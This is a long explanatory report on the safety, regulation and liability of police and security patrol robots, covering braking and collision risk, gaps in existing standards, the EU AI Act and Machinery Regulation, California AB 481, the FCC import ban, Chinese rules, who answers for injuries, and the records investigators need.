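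Several of these hazards depend on speed. The robot has about 153 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres a second (½ × 136 × 1.5²) and 17 joules, a ninth as much, at 0.5 metres a second.

A slower robot can also detect people later and still stop in time. With the same onboard stop as in the earlier braking example, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second takes 1.7 seconds and about 1.4 metres to halt. A child running towards it at three metres a second covers 5.1 metres in that time, so the sensor has to detect her 6.5 metres away. If the robot is moving at half a metre a second, the sensor only has to detect her 2.3 metres away.

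Standard figures for human movement can be misleading here. ISO 13855, which engineers use to position safeguards, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. With that figure, the faster robot would need to detect a person from only 4.1 metres away, which is 2.4 metres less than the distance needed for the running child. A footnote in the 2024 draft says engineers should consider whether such data suit the robot's users, especially children and elderly people.

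The third step is to estimate how often accidents would happen. Suppose 200 children a day come within reach of the robot, and one in 1,000 of them steps into its path too late for an adult to react. That is 73 children a year. If the sensors miss 1% of them, the robot would hit about three children every four years, and a fleet of 70 such robots would hit about 51 a year.

Better sensors alone are a poor solution, because proving that they were good enough would be impractical. To bring the fleet down to one collision a year, the sensors could miss at most one child in about 5,100. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 15,000 dummy runs without a miss. It is much easier to reduce the harm when the sensors miss a child, by limiting the robot's speed, covering its wheels with a skirt and giving it a soft shell. The shopping centre could also send the robot out only after closing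 time, which would remove nearly all of the risk to children and most of the risk to everyone else.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO's scope clause refers to reducing risks to "an acceptable level" but sets no numerical limit on injuries. The site's owner should record who accepted the risk and repeat the assessment after any change to the software, route or opening hours.

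### What no test covers

An officer could pass all of these tests with a robot and still rely on it too much. The ASTM tests measure whether she can drive the robot up stairs, but they don't check whether she would believe a map that wrongly marks a bedroom as searched. The contents list of the draft ISO 13482 includes clauses on mental stress, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot, but none on whether users trust it appropriately. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, an ASTM presentation by Prather, lists dynamic stability, emotional influence and contact with untrained users as gaps in existing standards.

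None of these standards tests a confrontation like the one in Hyannis either. A test could measure whether a robot gets up after a standard push. It would be harder to test how people behave around the robot, including whether a frightened man understands its instructions, whether the operator notices that he is surrendering, and whether officers go in sooner because they can see images from its camera.

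These gaps exist partly because the existing tests are designed to give results that can be compared between sites. For that reason, operators are supposed to practise the tests, which NIST says "are not intended to surprise anybody". But a test of reliance has to surprise the operator. An officer who has found one deliberate error in the map will look for the next one, so her second trial doesn't measure the same thing as her first.

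A reliance test would therefore need many officers with one or two surprises each, instead of one expert with 30 repetitions. The rest of the ASTM format could stay. The apparatus would be a furnished house, and the procedure would be an ordinary search. The metric would be the share of officers who catch a planted error, and a fault would be an officer walking into a room that nobody has checked. Even if 30 officers all caught the error, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, and recruiting them would take longer than running a robot up a staircase 30 times.

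## Which laws apply, and who answers for harm?

Very few laws deal specifically with police robots. The EU's AI Act bans some police uses of face recognition and will require human oversight of others, but it will probably not treat a simple patrol robot without face recognition as high-risk. The EU's machine-safety law excludes machines built specially for police. California requires police to get public approval for many robots, while most American states leave the decision to the police department. If a robot injures someone, the police, the manufacturer and the software supplier may all be liable, and a court may need the manufacturer's records to decide who is.

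### What the EU bans and what it calls high-risk

The AI Act sets rules according to what an AI system is for. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and the most important one for robots concerns *real-time remote biometric identification*, recognising people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features as they pass. Police may not normally do this in public places, so a patrol robot could not compare every passer-by with a list of wanted people. The exceptions are searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist attacks, and suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit each use, and a court or independent authority must approve it, normally in advance. The Act also bans software that predicts solely from a profile or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime.

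High-risk uses are legal but come with duties. These uses include searching recorded video for a face, recognising emotions from faces or voices, and profiling people during a police investigation. A robot that recognised people by their walk instead of their faces would still fall under these rules because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, biometric data can come from behaviour as well as the body.

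Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the police force or company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

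These duties cover most of the six checks for real human control, but Article 14 doesn't limit how many robots one person can supervise. A robot with a stop button might formally comply even if its supervisor had to watch 13 others. Two people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

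| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk patrol robot in November 2027 can keep selling that model after the December deadline without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. This grace period ends in August 2030 if the robot is intended for police, but has no end date if it is intended only for private security firms.

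### Is a patrol robot without face recognition high-risk?

It depends on what the robot is for. The Act's law-enforcement list covers systems that police use, or that others use on their behalf, to assess or profile people in certain ways. For a police patrol robot, the likely results are:

| What the robot does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an open window | Probably not | It assesses a building, not a person |
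| Reports someone in a closed car park | Probably not | It detects a person without evaluating him |
| Reports "loitering" | Unclear | It may only time how long someone stands still, or it may judge his behaviour |
| Reports that someone sounds angry | Yes | It infers an emotion from his voice |
| Tracks a man for a week to judge whether he is a burglar | Yes | It profiles him during an investigation |

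Having a guard check every alert doesn't change these answers. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so human involvement does not exempt it. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, says companies have to assess the system from end to end, so a simple robot that sends its video to a profiling program elsewhere would count as part of a profiling system.

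A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a minor task, such as sorting files, and doesn't materially influence decisions. The maker has to document why the exemption applies. A system that profiles people never qualifies, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission published its guidelines as a draft in May 2026, so their treatment of borderline cases could change.

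The robot's braking software might also make it high-risk. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside assessment. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component partly by its purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that recognises a child and stops the wheels would qualify, but software that only picks an efficient route probably would not.

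The amendment also moved machinery into a separate part of the Act, so most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2028. A robot that only reports open windows could therefore still need an outside assessment and human oversight for its braking software, but only if the Machinery Regulation covers the robot.

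### Machines built for the police

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The directive it replaces has nearly the same exclusion (European Union, 2019, consolidated text). The regulation takes over from the directive on 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

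The exclusion depends on how the manufacturer designed the machine, not on who buys it. Spot is a general-purpose robot sold mainly to industry, so the regulation should cover it even when the customer is a bomb squad. A humanoid designed from the start to restrain suspects would probably be excluded. A standard patrol robot with police markings should still be covered, because the markings don't make it specially designed for police use.

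A robot excluded from the regulation doesn't have to meet its safety requirements or the AI requirements that the Commission adds to them. The AI Act can still apply because of the robot's task, but a police robot that restrains people without profiling them might not fit anything on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The international standard for service robots also excludes "public force" robots. A robot designed to grab people could therefore face fewer product-safety rules than a hotel's robot vacuum.

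The exclusion makes some sense for tasks such as approaching danger or pushing through a barricade, which ordinary rules might forbid, but much less for brakes and batteries. A police force can close most of the gap with a purchase contract that requires the manufacturer to meet the Machinery Regulation except where the contract lists and justifies a departure.

### California's public vote and other American rules

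California's AB 481, in force since 2022, classes unmanned, remotely piloted ground and air vehicles as "military equipment". Before a police department buys or uses one, its elected governing body must approve a written policy at a public meeting. The department must publish the draft at least 30 days beforehand, and the draft must state the equipment's purpose, cost, training requirements and complaints procedure. The governing body must find, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same aim. San Francisco's 2022 vote on lethal robots was part of this process.

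Each year, the department must report how it used the equipment, the cost, any complaints and any violations of the policy. It must also hold a public meeting about the report, and the governing body then decides whether to renew its approval. AB 481 therefore gives elected officials a regular chance to end a programme that isn't working. However, it sets no minimum standard for the robots, so a council that favours them can approve almost anything.

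The wording may also exclude robots that steer themselves, such as the K5, because a department could argue that they are not "remotely piloted". Robots under less human control would then need less public approval, which would be odd.

Few other states had gone as far by 2023, when Isaacs and colleagues surveyed state laws and found very little regulation of police ground robots. New York lawmakers had proposed a ban on the use of force by robots, and a Rhode Island bill would have prohibited most police robots. Twenty states had laws on police drones, nearly all of which required a warrant in some form. Seven states had addressed weapons on drones, and only Illinois and Minnesota had addressed face recognition.

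Federal drone rules deal mainly with aviation safety. Under the ordinary small-drone rules, a pilot needs a certificate and must normally keep the aircraft in sight and below 400 feet (about 120 metres). Police can get waivers or fly under separate rules for government aircraft. A 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA authorises it. These rules don't stop police from filming a back garden, because limits on police searches come from the Constitution and state law.

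### The 2026 import ban

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security risks. New models on this list can't get the FCC authorisation they need for import or sale. Sidley Austin (2026) says the ban covers humanoids, four-legged robots and other ground robots on wheels or tracks, unless the Department of War grants conditional approval. The ban applies only to robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and have sensors and a network connection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

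The ban applies based on where a robot is made, so a robot that an American company makes abroad counts as foreign. Even final assembly in the United States may not be enough to avoid the ban. The test comes from federal "Buy American" rules, as Conventus Law explains, and under those rules the origin of the components generally matters too.

Police can keep the foreign robots they own and buy more of any model the FCC authorised before 28 July. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) say a waiver allows qualifying software updates until at least 1 January 2029. A department that expects to use a robot for five years should ask what happens after that date, because without updates a known security fault may go unfixed. A similar ban on new foreign drone models began in December 2025.

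The government's stated reasons for the ban include hacking and weak supply chains, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. These are reasonable worries about a robot that carries a networked camera around a police station. But the ban exempts sales to the federal government, according to Quartz (2026), and American-made robots can also be hacked. The ban also doesn't address physical safety, such as whether a robot stops for a child.

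### What Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari propose

The simplest way to regulate police robots would be to apply the rules that already apply to officers. Isaacs and colleagues call this *regulatory parity* and think it works better for limits than for powers. A search without a warrant invades someone's privacy whether an officer or a robot does it, so the limit on such searches should apply to both. Officers may pat down a suspect to protect themselves from hidden weapons, but a robot's operator is in no danger and doesn't need that power.

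They suggest asking three questions about each police task. Should a robot do it at all? Does the robot need the freedom that officers have? Would it cause the harms that the existing rules are meant to prevent? For a house search, the answers might be that police should send a robot only for a particular reason, such as suspected traps, and that they still need a warrant unless the resident consents.

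Parity isn't enough for them, because they think the law already regulates police too lightly. They therefore propose further safeguards:

- **Approval:** Elected lawmakers authorise a narrowly defined type of robot, and police return for permission when its abilities change. New York's police acquired their K5 and Spot without the city council's authorisation, using money from seized property.
- **Transparency:** Police publish where they use robots, what for, and whether the robots achieve their goals.
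- **Data:** The more data police combine about one person, the stricter the rules for access become. Tracking someone's movements over time requires a warrant.
- **Force:** Police never use autonomous weapons. If a city allows force by remote control, the weapon stays locked until a supervisor approves.
- **Other responders:** Once a drone shows that nobody is in immediate danger, police pass some mental-health and drug calls to civilians.
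- **Vendors:** Companies vet their police customers, meet safety thresholds and face lawsuits for false claims about what their robots achieve.

They also worry about robots that catch nearly every minor offence. Suppose police catch one jaywalker in 100 and fine him $200, so the average cost of jaywalking is $2. If robots catch half of all jaywalkers, the average cost rises to $100, and the fine would have to fall to $4 to restore the old level of deterrence. Lawmakers could instead let robots ignore small violations, as many speed cameras do.

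The transparency proposal would cost the least and would help with the others, since a council can't review a programme it doesn't know about. Requiring approval for each new ability is harder when robots get software updates every month. A workable rule might require a new vote only when an update lets the robot identify, follow, touch or punish people.

Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, also find significant gaps in American law that leave many departments with little guidance. They are more hopeful that robots could reduce police misconduct, and they propose 25 topics for a model law.

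### Chinese rules

Two Chinese laws matter for the traffic and patrol robots, although neither was written for robots. Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and only with clear signs. Operators may use the images for anything other than public security only with the separate consent of each person shown.

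Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, covers electronic equipment that collects evidence of violations. Authorities must have the equipment checked, mark it clearly and publish its location. They must also review its records before using them as evidence for a penalty. A spoken reminder to wear a helmet probably doesn't count as a penalty, which would explain why the Hangzhou robots can give so many without an officer's approval. If the robots issued fines, an officer would have to review the evidence for each one.

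The rule about publishing locations suits a fixed camera better than a robot dog that moves through a night market. Police could publish the robot's route, but someone would have to decide how far from it the robot may go to follow a person.

### Where private guards have more freedom

Many of these rules don't bind a private security company, even if it uses the same robot as the police.

| Rule | Police | Private guards |
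|---|---|---|
| AB 481's public vote | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| US constitutional limits on searches | Apply | Generally don't apply |
| EU list of high-risk law-enforcement uses | Applies | Applies only to work on behalf of police |
| EU rules on high-risk biometric systems | Apply | Apply |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Excludes robots built specially for police | Normally applies |

A shopping centre in California could therefore put a K5 in its car park without seeking approval. If it then gave all of the robot's video to the police, the police would gain a patrol robot that no elected body had approved. A city could prevent this by applying its approval rule to any robot whose data police receive regularly, whoever owns it.

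Private companies still face some constraints. They can't rely on the legal immunities that protect American governments from many lawsuits, and in the EU they must comply with data protection law. Customers can also switch shopping centres more easily than residents can switch police forces.

### One injury, four possible defendants

404 Media reports that Knightscope apologised for a "freakish accident" after its K5 robot hit a toddler in Palo Alto in 2016. Suppose the same thing happened in a city park where the police lease the robot, an officer supervises it from a control room, and a separate company supplies the software that detects people. Under American law, the family could consider claims against the police, the officer, the software company and the robot's manufacturer.

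**The supervisor** is liable for negligence only if she failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury. If the boy ran into the robot's path a second before the impact, she could not have stopped it. She is more likely to be liable if she had seen the robot brush against two other children that morning and left it running.

**The police department** chose the park, the opening hours and perhaps the speed limit. The family could argue that it was careless to run a 300-pound robot among toddlers. Isaacs and colleagues similarly question the choice to put one on narrow subway platforms in Times Square. But state laws often shield governments from lawsuits over policy choices, so a claim about skipped maintenance may have a better chance than one about the decision to use a robot.

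Isaacs and colleagues also worry about *qualified immunity*, which protects officers unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Courts often require an earlier case with nearly identical facts, and new kinds of robot will keep creating situations no court has seen. This is a serious obstacle to suing an officer who uses a robot to pin someone to a wall. It matters less in the park, because qualified immunity applies to claims about constitutional and similar federal rights, and an accidental collision usually doesn't violate the Constitution. The family would mostly rely on ordinary injury law.

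**The manufacturer** is liable if the robot had a defect that caused the injury. The family might show that a low skirt around the wheels or a contact strip would have prevented the injury at a reasonable cost. They might also argue that the company failed to warn the police that the sensors could miss a small child.

**The software supplier** may have caused the defect, for example with an update that made the robot worse at detecting objects near the ground. American courts disagree on whether software alone is a "product" under product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It has no exclusion for police machines, so it should cover some robots that the Machinery Regulation leaves out.

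The family's main difficulty is proof. In Palo Alto, Knightscope based its account of the accident on sensor data that it held. Isaacs and colleagues discuss a proposal to presume that the vendor is at fault if the victim wasn't careless, unless the vendor can use the robot's data to show otherwise. This seems fair because the company can read records that a toddler's parents can't.

### Should more autonomy mean more liability?

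With self-driving cars, responsibility is expected to move from the driver to the manufacturer as the car does more of the driving. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police robots might need the reverse. They distinguish three situations:

| What happened | Who should probably pay |
|---|---|
| Police used a working robot for a harmful purpose | Police |
| Police gave the robot a proper task and it malfunctioned | Vendor, unless police used it carelessly |
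| The robot did its task in an unexpected and dangerous way | Both |

A police robot might catch a robber but injure bystanders during the chase. Isaacs and colleagues think police should bear more liability for those injuries if they gave the robot more autonomy, because there is no evidence that robots are better than people at judging suspicion or danger. Greater liability would discourage departments from automating those judgements.

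The argument for higher liability is weaker for collisions. A robot with onboard sensors can brake sooner than a remote operator can, so if all autonomous functions carried higher liability, a department could choose the less safe option of leaving braking to the operator. Higher liability should apply to automated decisions about whom to chase or detain, but not to automatic braking.

Some victims would still get nothing, so Isaacs and colleagues propose a compensation fund based on the American one for vaccine injuries. Vendors and buyers would pay into it, and victims could claim without proving fault. Regulators would charge more for models that cause more harm.

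Suppose there are 500 robots of each of two models, and the average claim is $50,000. If one model injures two people a year and the other eight, the levies would be $200 and $800 per robot. The $600 difference is under 3% of the $21,000 lease San Antonio was offered, so many buyers might ignore it. But over five years, the lower levy would save a manufacturer's customers $3,000 per robot, which could easily pay for a wheel skirt. The fund should publish its claims, because otherwise quick settlements could hide a pattern of accidents.

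### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of these accidents concentrated on operator or pilot error and gave less weight to confusing controls and automation.

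In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was wrong to look away from the road, though her job was to monitor a car that rarely required her to intervene. The company had also disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving, and its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

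The supervisor of the robot in the park could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the shift log, and "the operator failed to intervene" is a simpler explanation than a gap in the sensor's field of view. A department might put her there partly so that somebody is responsible. Some operators do deserve part of the blame, such as one who switches off an alarm to watch football, so investigators need to know what the supervisor could see, how long she had and what else she was doing.

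Officers can also shift blame to the robot by saying they acted only because it flagged someone. The same records help here, because they show what the alert contained and whether the officer opened it.

### Records an investigator would need

After the collision in the park, an investigator would want to answer these questions:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Did the robot detect the boy? | Raw sensor data and the software's detections, from 30 seconds before |
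| Did it try to stop? | Speed, brake commands and motor current |
| What could the supervisor see? | The video and alerts on her screen, including any delay |
| Did she have time? | Other alerts and tasks open at that moment |
| Had anything changed? | Software version, route, speed limit and recent repairs |

All of these records need timestamps from synchronized clocks. If the robot's clock and the control room's differ by two seconds, the investigator might be unable to tell whether the supervisor pressed stop before or after the impact.

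The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and users generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Makers must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. The Commission must also reflect these logging and reporting duties in the Machinery Regulation. None of these duties apply to a patrol robot that isn't high-risk, and for an American one, the only such requirements may be those in the contract.

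Keeping everything would create a privacy problem, since the robot films thousands of people uninvolved in any accident. Isaacs and colleagues suggest recording whole deployments and deleting the video after a set period unless it relates to an investigation. The robot could automatically save its data after a hard stop, a collision, a fall or a press of the help button. Other video should still be kept long enough for someone to complain. In California, an injured person normally has six months to file a claim against a city, so deleting the video after 30 days could destroy the evidence before the city hears about the injury.

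A department can get most of this through its contract with the manufacturer. The contract should:

- give the department and independent investigators direct access to the raw data
- forbid the manufacturer from altering or deleting data after an incident
- require notice of each software change, and a copy of the version in use at the time
- state who answers the help button and who pays if nobody does
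- require insurance, and stop the manufacturer from shifting the cost of its own defects to the city
- let the city publish incident reports, including near misses and total hours of operation

The last item would make the reports useful beyond one case, because a city can't judge a figure like three collisions without knowing whether the robots ran for 3,000 hours or 300,000.

### Regulate the task or the machine?

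The FCC's ban and AB 481 regulate machines. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses mostly regulates tasks.

Rules about machines are easier to enforce than rules about how they are used. Customs officers can check where a robot was made, and a council can count how many its police own. Physical safety also depends on the machine, because a 136-kilogram robot can crush a foot whether it is looking for burglars or lost children. But such rules go out of date, and their limits can be arbitrary. The import ban does not cover a 1.9-kilogram robot with a good camera, and AB 481 may not cover a robot that steers itself.

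A rule about tasks fits better when the harm comes from how police use the robot. Police can use the same Spot robot to inspect a bomb or film a protest, and most people would want different rules for each. But applying a rule about tasks requires someone to find out what the robot actually did. The AI Act relies heavily on the purpose the maker declares, and the owner of a robot marketed for "site monitoring" may use it to track people.

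Having separate rules for buying a robot and for using it would avoid much of this. A robot would have to meet requirements for braking, stability, logging and security before it could be bought, with no general exception for police. Searching homes, identifying people, following them and using force would each need separate approval. A police department would then have to ask the council before sending its bomb robot to watch a protest, even if it had owned the robot for years.
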